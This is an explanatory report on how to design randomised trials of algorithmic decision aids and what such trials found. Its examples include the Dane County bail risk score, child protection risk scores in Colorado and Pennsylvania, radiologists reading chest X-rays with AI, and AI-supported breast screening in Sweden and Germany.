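Medical researchers already use stepped wedge trials, in which hospitals or doctors start using a treatment at different times. To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi add people who stop using the tool at different times. They call this design a stepped double wedge.

The evaluator divides the trial into periods and randomly assigns each decision-maker to one of several schedules, which determine when the software shows or hides the advice. The table shows a three-month trial with 60 people. The group sizes come from Wang and Baiocchi's formula, which minimises the worst-case total error across the four estimates.

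| Schedule | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Shown | Shown | Shown | 11 |
| Never | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | 13 |
| Start in month 2 | Hidden | Shown | Shown | 10 |
| Start in month 3 | Hidden | Hidden | Shown | 11 |
| Stop in month 2 | Shown | Hidden | Hidden | 7 |
| Stop in month 3 | Shown | Shown | Hidden | 8 |

In month 3, the evaluator estimates the global effect by comparing "Always" with "Never". Comparing "Start in month 3" with "Never" gives the immediate effect, and comparing "Always" with "Start in month 3" gives the habituation effect. The skilling effect is the difference between "Stop in month 3" and "Never".

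In Wang and Baiocchi's own version, each period contains a single decision. Month-long periods are easier to manage, but new users will have formed some habits by the end of their first month, so the estimate of the immediate effect will include some habituation.

The design's main drawback is lower precision. In month 2, 43 of the 60 people contribute to the estimate of the global effect, because people who will lose the tool in month 3 still count as always having had it, and those who will get it in month 3 count as never having had it. In month 3, only 24 contribute. If the evaluator gave the tool to half the staff throughout, all 60 would contribute in every month. Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering that simpler design when there are few decision-makers.

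They also compared the double wedge with randomising cases. In one of their models, people become more likely to agree with the algorithm the longer they use it. If *p* is the share of cases that show the advice, *μ* is the share of recommendations that are right and *β* is the growth in agreement, then in a long trial that randomises cases the error approaches

error = −(1 − *p*)(2*μ* − 1)*β*

With advice in half of cases, an algorithm that is right 80 percent of the time and a 20-point growth in agreement, the error is −0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.06. The trial would understate the average benefit by 6 percentage points. (It may seem odd that growing deference adds to the benefit. In this model people accept right and wrong advice equally readily, so more agreement raises accuracy whenever the algorithm is right more than half the time. Experts who are good at spotting its mistakes would not fit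 the model.)

The double wedge avoids this error, but its estimates vary more by chance. In simulations of the same model, it needed about 175 decision-makers before its total error was smaller when agreement grew by 20 points, about 830 when it grew by 10, and nearly 3,700 when it grew by 5. If people gradually learned which advice to trust, about 260 were enough for a change of 10 points. The median trial in the review had 89 decision-makers.

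For most offices, then, the double wedge is a poor choice if they only want to measure the global effect. But it can also measure the other three effects, which a trial that randomises cases can't do without strong assumptions about how behaviour changes.

### How many cases and how many people

Suppose 10 percent of cases end badly and the evaluator wants to be able to detect a fall to 8 percent. The usual formula for the number of cases in each arm (with and without the tool) is

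*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The result is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 cases per arm.

This is roughly right for a trial that randomises cases. If the evaluator randomises decision-makers, one person's cases tend to turn out more alike than cases from different people, so each extra case from the same person adds less information. To allow for this, the evaluator multiplies the sample by

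1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of cases per person and *r* is the correlation between outcomes of the same person's cases. With 50 cases each and a correlation of only 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98. The trial now needs about 6,350 cases per arm, or 127 decision-makers on each side.

Running the trial for longer doesn't solve the problem. Even if each person decided 500 cases, the trial would need about 70 people per arm, and no number of cases would bring that below 64. A court with ten judges therefore could not detect this fall by randomising judges. It could join with other courts, or randomise cases and vary the judges' exposure to check for spillover. It could also measure decisions instead, where the effects are often larger. Detecting a fall in detention from 30 to 25 percent takes about 1,250 cases per arm before the adjustment for people.

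Other requirements increase the sample size further. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that testing whether an effect differs between groups, such as black and white defendants, takes about four times the sample needed to test for the effect itself. Its stricter significance threshold of 0.005 would raise the 6,350 cases to about 10,800. It allows a looser threshold for registered trials with more than 1,000 participants per arm, but a trial with 127 judges per arm would hardly qualify.

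The evaluator also needs to decide which defendants to include when counting missed hearings. If the count includes only released defendants, the two arms may not be comparable because of selective labels. Including all defendants keeps the arms comparable, but a tool could then reduce missed hearings just by making judges detain more people. The evaluator should therefore report the detention rate as well.

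### Running the tool silently first

Before showing scores to decision makers, an office can run the tool in the background and save its output. This costs little, affects no decisions, and can reveal faults such as the false zeros in Allegheny County's data.

A silent run also helps in planning the trial, because it measures how common bad outcomes are, how many high-risk warnings staff would get in a week, and how often staff already decide as the tool would recommend. Suppose they do so in 95 of 100 cases. Following the tool's recommendations could then change only five decisions per 100. To reduce bad outcomes from 10 to 8 per 100 cases, switching to the tool's recommendation would have to prevent a bad outcome in at least two of those five. The office might sensibly decide not to run the trial.

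The silent run can't show how people will react to the scores, but it is worth continuing in the comparison group once the trial starts. The evaluator needs the hidden recommendations to calculate how often staff agree with the tool without seeing its output. The developer must also leave the algorithm unchanged during the trial, or the results will come from a mixture of versions.

### Withholding a score and imposing one

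The usual justification for randomising is that nobody has good evidence on whether the score helps or harms, so neither group of cases is clearly getting worse treatment. This is also the reply to people who object that a trial withholds a useful score from half the cases, or that it exposes people to an unproven one. The justification no longer applies if the silent run shows, for instance, that the tool badly overestimates the risk for one group of families.

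When a trial hides scores from workers, a hotline's computer may give a child the highest possible risk score while the worker closes the call. The office should decide in advance whether anyone will look at hidden scores and when that person must intervene. If someone does intervene, the case should stay in its original group in the analysis, because removing the most alarming cases from one group would bias the comparison.

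The double wedge also has the problem that it takes the tool away from people who may have come to depend on it. In the invented example, their decisions would then be worse than if they had never used it. A hospital could measure the loss of skill more safely on old cases with known outcomes.

The *Principles and Guidelines*, published in 2026, contain 33 recommendations for trials of AI assistance. Several would prevent common mistakes in trials on real cases. Evaluators should choose one main outcome and register the plan before they start. They should set numerical limits for pausing the trial, and record harms such as over-reliance and loss of skill in both groups. They should log whether people used the tool, but base the main analysis on who was assigned to have it. Judges who choose to open a score may differ from those who don't, so comparing users with non-users would lose the benefit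 of randomisation.

The ethical advice fits court trials less well because it focuses on the people who use the AI. The advice is to obtain their informed consent and offer the comparison group the tool afterwards. These steps may satisfy a judge, but they don't help a defendant whose case is over. Asking defendants for consent is also difficult, because someone facing jail may not feel free to refuse. If many do refuse, the results will apply only to the kind of defendant who agrees.

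The guidelines are also untested as a set. The paper that presents them recommends that experts review them and researchers pilot them before anyone relies on them to design studies, so for now they are best used as a checklist.

### Testing under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, Article 60 of the AI Act lets developers test high-risk systems in real conditions, but they need a plan that sets out the test's aims, methods, location, population, duration and monitoring, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. Developers must generally also get freely given, informed consent from test subjects before the test starts, under the provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*.

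Article 60 applies to "providers or prospective providers", so an agency that has bought a finished tool should get legal advice on whether the article covers its own trial.

The Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems (Article 14) is not yet in force. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed it, along with most other duties for such systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that already have their own safety rules (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). A trial of a stand-alone risk score that starts now and lasts more than a year could be running when the oversight duty begins. If the agency then has to change the screen or retrain staff, the evaluator will need to analyse the periods before and after the change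 separately.

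## What trials in courts and child protection found

Researchers have run randomised trials of risk scores on real cases in a Wisconsin court and in child protection agencies in Colorado and Pennsylvania. In Wisconsin, the judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendations more often when the judge saw them, but the decisions were not detectably better. In one Colorado county, social workers who saw a score did not investigate high-scoring families more often, yet the children had fewer hospital admissions for injuries.

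### One judge in Dane County

Imai and colleagues believe that the Dane County trial was the first to randomise whether judges saw an algorithmic risk score in real cases. It ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the PSA printout only for even-numbered cases. Only the clerk knew the next number, so prosecutors could not time a case to get or avoid the score.

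The published results cover 1,891 cases, about 40 percent of those in the trial. One judge decided them all, and each defendant appears only once. These percentages come from Imai and colleagues' counts:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Signature bond, followed by a new arrest | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 52.4% | 53.1% |

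The judge set cash bail about equally often with and without seeing the formula's recommendation. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2 points), which is unlikely to be due to chance. The judge must therefore have added bail in some cases where the formula recommended it and dropped bail in about as many where the formula did not.

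### Why randomising gets round the missing outcomes

To find out whether those changes helped, an analyst has to count both harmful releases, which free people who go on to offend, and needless detentions, which hold people who would not have offended. Records show the harmful releases but, because of selective labels, not the needless detentions. A randomised trial can still measure how much the score changes the number of needless detentions, though not the number itself.

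Suppose a trial gives these results per 1,000 cases:

| | Judge alone | Judge with score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained | 300 | 330 | +30 |
| Released and offended | 140 | 120 | −20 |
| Released and did not offend | 560 | 550 | −10 |

Because the court assigned cases at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would not offend if released. The judge either releases these people safely or detains them needlessly. With the score, there are 10 fewer safe releases, so there must be about 10 more needless detentions.

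The same argument in symbols uses *D* for the number detained, *H* for the number of harmful releases and *p* for the number who would offend if released. Of the people detained, *p* − *H* would have offended, so the number of needless detentions is

*N* = *D* − (*p* − *H*) = *D* + *H* − *p*

Nobody knows *p*, but it is the same in both groups and cancels out when the analyst subtracts one group from the other:

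change in *N* = change in *D* + change in *H* = 30 − 20 = 10

Needless detentions rise from 240 to 250 if 200 of every 1,000 defendants would offend, and from 40 to 50 if 400 would. The court can't tell which rate is true, but the increase is 10 in both cases. The score has therefore prevented 20 harmful releases and added 10 needless detentions, which is an improvement for anyone who thinks a needless detention is less than twice as bad as a harmful release.

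In Dane County, cash bail takes the place of detention. Cash bail rose by 0.4 points and harmful releases fell by 1.1, so needless bail fell by about 0.7. The two kinds of mistake, harmful releases and needless bail, together fell by about 1.7 points.

Chance could easily produce a change of that size. The margin of error, calculated from the counts alone, is about 7 points in either direction, so the score could have prevented a fair number of mistakes or caused some. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' characteristics, used slightly updated data, and also found no statistically significant change.

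The paper calls its estimates relatively precise, but the trial had little chance of detecting a benefit. If the score only moved the judge towards the recommendation, it changed about 5.6 percent of decisions. Even if all those changes had been right, the error rate would have fallen by only 5.6 percentage points, which a trial with this margin of error could easily miss. The result is better evidence that the score seldom changed the judge's decisions than that it contained no useful information.

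The cancellation depends on two assumptions. One is that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If the judge told some defendants that a computer had rated them high risk, and this frightened them into behaving, *p* would differ between the two groups.

The other assumption is no spillover between cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each person's first case to make this more believable, but the judge could still learn from scores in other people's cases, or pay less attention to a score that appears only half the time.

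### Why the formula alone can only be bounded

The same equation applies if the formula decides instead of the judge. An analyst can easily count how many people the formula would detain, but *H* is difficult to estimate because the trial has no group in which the formula decided alone. Randomising therefore doesn't supply outcomes for the people whom the judge detained and the formula would have released.

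Suppose that, in the group where the judge decided alone, the formula would have detained 200 of the 700 people the judge released, and released 90 of the 300 the judge detained. Of those 200, the records show that 60 offended and 140 did not. The formula would therefore have prevented 60 harmful releases and added 140 needless detentions. The effect of releasing the other 90 depends on how many of them would have offended:

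| Change if the formula decided | None of the 90 would offend | All 90 would offend |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful releases | −60 | +30 |
| Needless detentions | +50 | +140 |
| All mistakes | −10 | +170 |

Needless detentions rise in both columns, so this conclusion does not depend on the missing outcomes. The total number of mistakes could rise or fall. The range would be narrower if the judge and the formula disagreed less often about whom to detain. A second group of cases, in which the judge has seen the recommendation, can also narrow the range, because the judge then releases some people whom the same judge would otherwise have detained.

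The real data show much the same pattern. The formula clearly produced more needless bail than the judge, but the difference in harmful releases was generally not statistically significant. For new arrests, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's decisions were preferable to the formula's if needless bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a harmful release.

This result may reflect the county's table more than the PSA's scores. The published rates of disagreement imply that the formula recommended cash bail in roughly 37 percent of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25 percent. A more lenient table would have produced fewer bail recommendations from the same scores, and so less needless bail. When Angelova and colleagues compared judges in another city with an algorithm that released the same share of people, most of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The two findings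 are compatible because the comparisons differ and the Dane County judge may have been better than most.

An analyst can use the same data to test an algorithm that the court has never used, provided the algorithm can produce a recommendation for every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Llama 3, an open-source language model from Meta, by giving it the facts that go into the PSA. Llama 3 would have imposed much more needless bail than the judge did in every group of defendants. It is far behind current models, so the finding is a poor guide to what a newer one would recommend.

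They also found that it would be best to show the judge the PSA only in cases with fairly high scores for both missed hearings and new arrests, plus the flag for violence. This rule would have reduced mistakes by an estimated 1 percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

The trial's greatest limitation is that it studied only one judge. Adding more cases would make the estimates for this judge more precise, but would not show how other judges would respond. Imai and colleagues report some signs that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men. The share of women who got cash bail was 21 percent without the score and 16 percent with it, but with only about 200 women in each group, a difference of that size could be due to chance. Even if the effect is real, it might be specific to this judge.

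### Fewer injuries in a large Colorado county

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, report a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. When someone reports a family to the county's child protection hotline, a team of about five social workers usually discusses the report on the next weekday morning. The team decides whether to send an investigator, which it does for about 30 percent of reports.

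From November 2020 to March 2022, the county randomly chose which households' scores the teams could see. The score runs from 1 to 20 and estimates the chance that a child will enter foster care within two years. That chance is less than 0.5 percent at a score of 1 and 48 percent at 20. The score mainly summarises the family's past contact with child protection and does not use the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly all of the history it summarises.

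The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Households kept their original assignment if someone reported them again. Teams were free to ignore the tool, but they recorded the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records. Hospitals record an injury whether or not an investigator has visited the family, so the comparison could include all the children in both groups.

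Children whose scores were visible had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. The p-value was 0.068, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. An earlier version of the paper reported a 29 percent fall. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries and visits related to drugs, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046.

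The evidence for a benefit is reasonably good but not conclusive. Grimon and Mills registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them, and a simpler count of the same visits gives a p-value of 0.10. All six outcomes did move in the direction of a benefit, though. The most striking result, a 60 percent fall in the share of children with the worst hospital records, comes from an analysis that they did not register in advance.

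For 11 percent of the children assigned to have a visible score, workers tried to open the score but the tool was temporarily unavailable. Those children did about as well as the group without scores, which supports the view that seeing the score caused the improvement.

### How children could benefit without more high-score investigations

Without the score, child protection teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, and showing them the score hardly changed this. The total number of investigations did not rise either.

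One reason is that a team decides whether to investigate a particular allegation. State law requires an investigation if a caller clearly describes sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and a low score. A family with a long history gets a high score, but the team should not investigate if the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect as the law defines them. Another visit may also achieve little soon after the last one, and investigators had visited 30 percent of the highest-scoring children in the previous year.

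The teams seem instead to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Suppose two children score 15. One caller reports an old worry the agency has already looked into, and the other reports that a violent partner has just moved in. If the score prompts the team to ask what has changed, it may investigate the second family instead of the first. The number of investigations at that score stays the same, but one more child who needs help gets it.

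Grimon and Mills tested this idea by looking at the children whom teams decided not to investigate. Later harm among these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower if the team had seen the score, though this estimate is only marginally significant. The two groups of families were alike at the start and the teams investigated about the same share of each, so the teams with the score probably left fewer endangered children without a visit. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had used the score, compared with 6 percent when it had not.

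The teams' notes give some idea of how this happened. When the score was available, the notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4 points more likely to contain words about timing, such as "new" or "prior". The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills think the tool saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for the new report.

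The researchers acknowledge that any reminder to think about family history might have worked as well as the score. A trial could test this by adding a third group of teams that get the reminder but no score.

Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm did better together than either would have alone. The evidence for the comparison with the algorithm alone is weaker, because no group of families had their cases decided by the algorithm alone. Grimon and Mills used a hypothetical rule of investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the rule's favour, that skipping a visit would have done no harm to children whom workers had investigated but who fell outside the rule. They tried a range of values for how much a visit helps children who would have been investigated only under the rule.

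Even under that assumption, children did slightly better when workers used the score than they would have under the rule, however much a visit realistically helps. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, but the true gap is probably larger because the assumption favors the rule. The trial provides weaker evidence for complementarity than for showing workers the score.

Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with such scores, but with it the rates were similar. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Estimated gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank, but the reductions were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper had reported a highly significant reduction in these gaps, but Grimon and Mills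 traced that result to an error in how they had used their statistical software.

### More services for high-risk children in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received the risk score alongside the usual case records.

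The tool predicts whether a child will be in foster care two years later, but it doesn't recommend a response. In StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Baron described it as a way of "nudging the supervisor and the workers" to pay particular attention to a family.

In this county, children with the highest predicted risk received more services and entered foster care more often when supervisors could see the score, while little changed for the rest. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

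The fall in later reports is encouraging, but it is harder to interpret than a fall in injuries. Children may have been safer, but more foster placements could also reduce reports without any change in how parents behave, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents a neighbour or teacher might have reported. Services could increase reports, because they bring families into contact with more professionals who have a duty to report what they see. An evaluator could learn more by adding hospital records or by looking separately at children who stayed at home, although the score may also affect which children stay.

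The increase in placements also makes the tool's accuracy harder to check later. If supervisors place more high-scoring children in foster care because of their scores, the score will seem to predict foster care better than before. The agency should therefore check accuracy using children whose scores nobody saw.

### Little change in Douglas County

In 2025, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published the results of a third trial, held in Douglas County, Colorado, a different county from the one Grimon and Mills studied. The county introduced its tool in February 2019 as a year-long trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The same centre developed the very similar tool used in Grimon and Mills's county. Both tools give a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of foster care within two years, and neither uses the new allegation to calculate it.

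Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that workers who had the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and treated low-risk cases much as before. Grimon and Mills add that discussions became a little shorter, and that the trial had too little statistical power to detect effects on children's later outcomes, partly because COVID-19 disrupted it.

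Douglas County's method of randomising also made such effects harder to find. The county assigned the tool to teams on particular days, so a family could come before a team with the score one time and a team without it the next. If half the teams had the score, a family that first came before a team without it and was then reported twice more would have a 75 percent chance of coming before at least one team with it. Many families in the comparison group would therefore have received some of the treatment, which shrinks any difference in later outcomes. Grimon and Mills avoided this by keeping each household in the same group throughout.

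### Why the three results differ

| | Large Colorado county | Northampton County | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Teams of about five | Supervisors | Teams |
| Decision | Whether to investigate | Which cases need closer scrutiny | Whether to investigate |
| When they saw it | After hearing the allegation, before deliberating | Alongside the case records | After reaching a first view |
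| Response to high scores | No more investigations | More placements and services | Slightly more investigations |
| Later outcomes | Fewer injuries | Fewer reports | Too little power to tell |

Teamwork might explain the benefit that Grimon and Mills found, since groups often judge better than individuals, but the evidence for this is weak. Douglas County also used teams, and Northampton reported benefits from giving the score to supervisors. Within Grimon and Mills's county, the estimated benefit was greater in larger teams, but the difference was not statistically significant, and team sizes were not randomly assigned.

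Private information doesn't explain why the trials' results differed either. Workers in both Colorado counties knew what the caller had said, which was not an input to the algorithm. The Dane County judge had a police affidavit that the PSA did not use, yet the judge's decisions did not detectably improve. Such information lets people contribute to a decision and can give a team a sensible reason to set aside a high score, but they may not combine it well with the algorithm's information.

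The stage of the decision better explains the different responses to high scores. At the hotline stage, the law ties the decision to a specific allegation, while the score describes a family's general risk. In Northampton, the question was which cases deserved more attention, and general risk is much more relevant to that. Supervisors there could also offer services or closer supervision, whereas the Colorado teams mainly had to choose whether to investigate.

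When the team sees the score may also matter. In Grimon and Mills's county, the team saw it before deliberating, so it could influence which questions the workers asked. In Douglas County, the team was supposed to reach a first view before opening the score, and transcripts of the meetings suggest that workers usually kept to that view. However, participants in Green and Chen's laboratory experiments, who had not just defended an opinion to colleagues, predicted slightly better when they answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate.

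Statistical power and the choice of outcomes may explain most of the apparent conflict over whether children benefited. Grimon and Mills's estimate for injuries is so uncertain that a trial like theirs would detect a true 10 percent reduction only about one time in seven. Douglas County could therefore have had a worthwhile benefit that its trial missed. The benefit in Grimon and Mills's county may be real but smaller than 21 percent, because statistically significant estimates from trials with limited power tend to be too large.

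Grimon and Mills also checked outcomes in child protection agency records. Repeat reports fell by about 5 percent, which was not statistically significant, and there was no detectable change in foster care placements. Those records alone would have shown no clear benefit to children, as in Douglas County. The benefit reported in Northampton, by contrast, was in agency records. The three trials would be easier to compare if the Northampton and Douglas County cases were also linked to hospital data.

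The counties differed in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. A single agency could test the effect of order directly by randomising whether its teams open the score before or after they state a first view. It would also need a group without the score, to check whether either order is better than having no score.

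## Comparing laboratory and field results in medicine

Medicine offers the best chance to compare laboratory and field results within one domain, because 149 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi collected were medical. Researchers have tested doctors who used algorithms to assess stored scans and invented patients, and have also studied the use of similar tools in hospitals and screening programmes.

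### Radiologists and stored chest X-rays

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, so the task resembled their normal job. The radiologists estimated the probability of each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

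The researchers randomly varied whether a radiologist saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither alongside the X-ray. The AI used only the X-ray, so the history could give radiologists information that the AI lacked. Green and Chen's participants had almost no information that their algorithm lacked.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if it agreed with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists. The specialists read every case, which avoids selective labels, but they may sometimes be wrong.

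The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78 percent of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions moved their estimates about 18 percent closer to those predictions but did not improve their average accuracy. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

The average did not change because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Seeing the AI's prediction helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when the AI was unsure, and when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was wrong.

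Agarwal and colleagues trace this pattern to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although both predictions came partly from the same image. The model behind this finding is

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(own odds)

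The likelihood ratio is the probability of the AI's prediction if the condition is present, divided by its probability if the condition is absent. An ideal reader would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would calculate the ratio given what they had already seen in the image. The radiologists had *b* below *d* and behaved as if the ratio did not depend on what they had seen.

Suppose 20 percent of patients have a condition, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and raises the estimate to 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1. The AI also reports 50 percent, because of the same shadow. It has added nothing, so the estimate should stay where it is. A radiologist who takes the report as fresh evidence will multiply the odds by 4 and reach 80 percent. If the radiologist also gives the AI half weight (*b* = 0.5), the odds double and the estimate is 67 percent, which is still too high. (The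 numbers are invented.)

Double counting can make the AI's advice harmful, but giving the advice too little weight cannot do so by itself, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction. Telling these radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the underweighting but could make the double counting worse, as it would in the example. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which compares its own experiment on AI recommendations with the radiologists' data, also reports that people gave AI advice too little weight.

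Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, and the participants did about as well as the radiologists who had first read the same scans for Stanford's hospital. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital would usually do best to give each case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. They calculated this from the experiment's data and did not test it on patients.

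### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

The largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening, MASAI, assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

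*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the same women. Sánchez (2026) summarises that analysis in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

| | Standard reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
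| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They help with the problem of selective labels, because doctors may still diagnose a missed cancer in a woman who was not recalled.

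The trial tested whether AI raised the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 percent and found that it did not. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, but the confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity can overstate the benefit of AI, because sensitivity goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, even if no fewer appear later. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, which was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 0.805 in the AI group. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in that group, but there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers. The next screening round might have caught some of the remaining extra cancers in time, and others might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

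*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a non-randomised German study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The AI tool tagged 57 percent of examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, an alert called the safety net marked the area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

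Radiologists chose, case by case, whether to use the software that displayed the AI's results. Because they could see the "normal" tags beforehand, some read the tagged examinations with the AI software and switched to their usual viewer for the rest. The usual viewer had a better zoom, and its annotations were easier to share with colleagues who were not using the AI. The two groups were no longer comparable, so the researchers had to change their analysis plan.

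Before correction, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the other group. After the researchers weighted the cases to adjust for the AI's tag and for which radiologists had read them, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7. The adjusted rate was 17.6 percent higher in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 5.7 to 30.8 percent, and recalls did not increase. A check using a sham treatment found almost no effect, as it should have, but its margin of error was about 10 percentage points either way.

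More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become invasive. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the tool. PRAIM usefully supports MASAI's findings but would be weak evidence on its own.

In a laboratory study, *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten dental specialists who had just diagnosed mouth lesions from images with an AI's help. The specialists expected to use such a tool mainly for complex or ambiguous cases. Some of the German radiologists did almost the opposite, more because of the software than because of the difficulty of the case.

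### Why screening did better than the experiment

The chest X-ray experiment did not predict the gains in breast screening, but both results can be right because the studies tested different interventions. Agarwal and colleagues added a prediction to an otherwise unchanged task. MASAI also changed how many radiologists read each mammogram, which directed more of their attention to high-risk women, so its results can't be credited to the AI's advice alone. To separate the effect of the advice from the effect of changing the number of readers, a trial would need a third group in which radiologists saw the AI's marks but two of them still read every mammogram.

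Some workflows avoid the problem of combining advice with one's own judgement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so they could not double count its evidence in their first readings. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than ordinary double reading.

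The experiment's recommendation about dividing up cases has therefore held up better than its average result might suggest. MASAI applied this only in part, using AI to replace the second reader for most women but never to decide alone. Eisemann and colleagues calculated from PRAIM's data that if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI, and recalls 15 percent lower.

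The form of the advice may matter too. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when doctors can easily check its output, for example when it marks a spot on an image. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment got only a list of probabilities, which didn't show them where to look. No trial has yet tested this explanation.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

In other experiments, wrong advice made readers of mammograms much less accurate. Sánchez describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists received suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. In another experiment, ten British screening readers looked at cases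 that included cancers the AI had missed. They typically found 71 percent of these cancers unaided and 39 percent with the AI.

PRAIM's counts are also consistent with the idea that a "normal" tag makes people look less carefully. Among examinations that the AI tagged as normal, radiologists found 25 cancers in about 107,000 women in the group without AI. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group's 155,000 tagged examinations, but they found 20. The numbers are small, however, and the radiologists' choice of cases could explain part of the shortfall.

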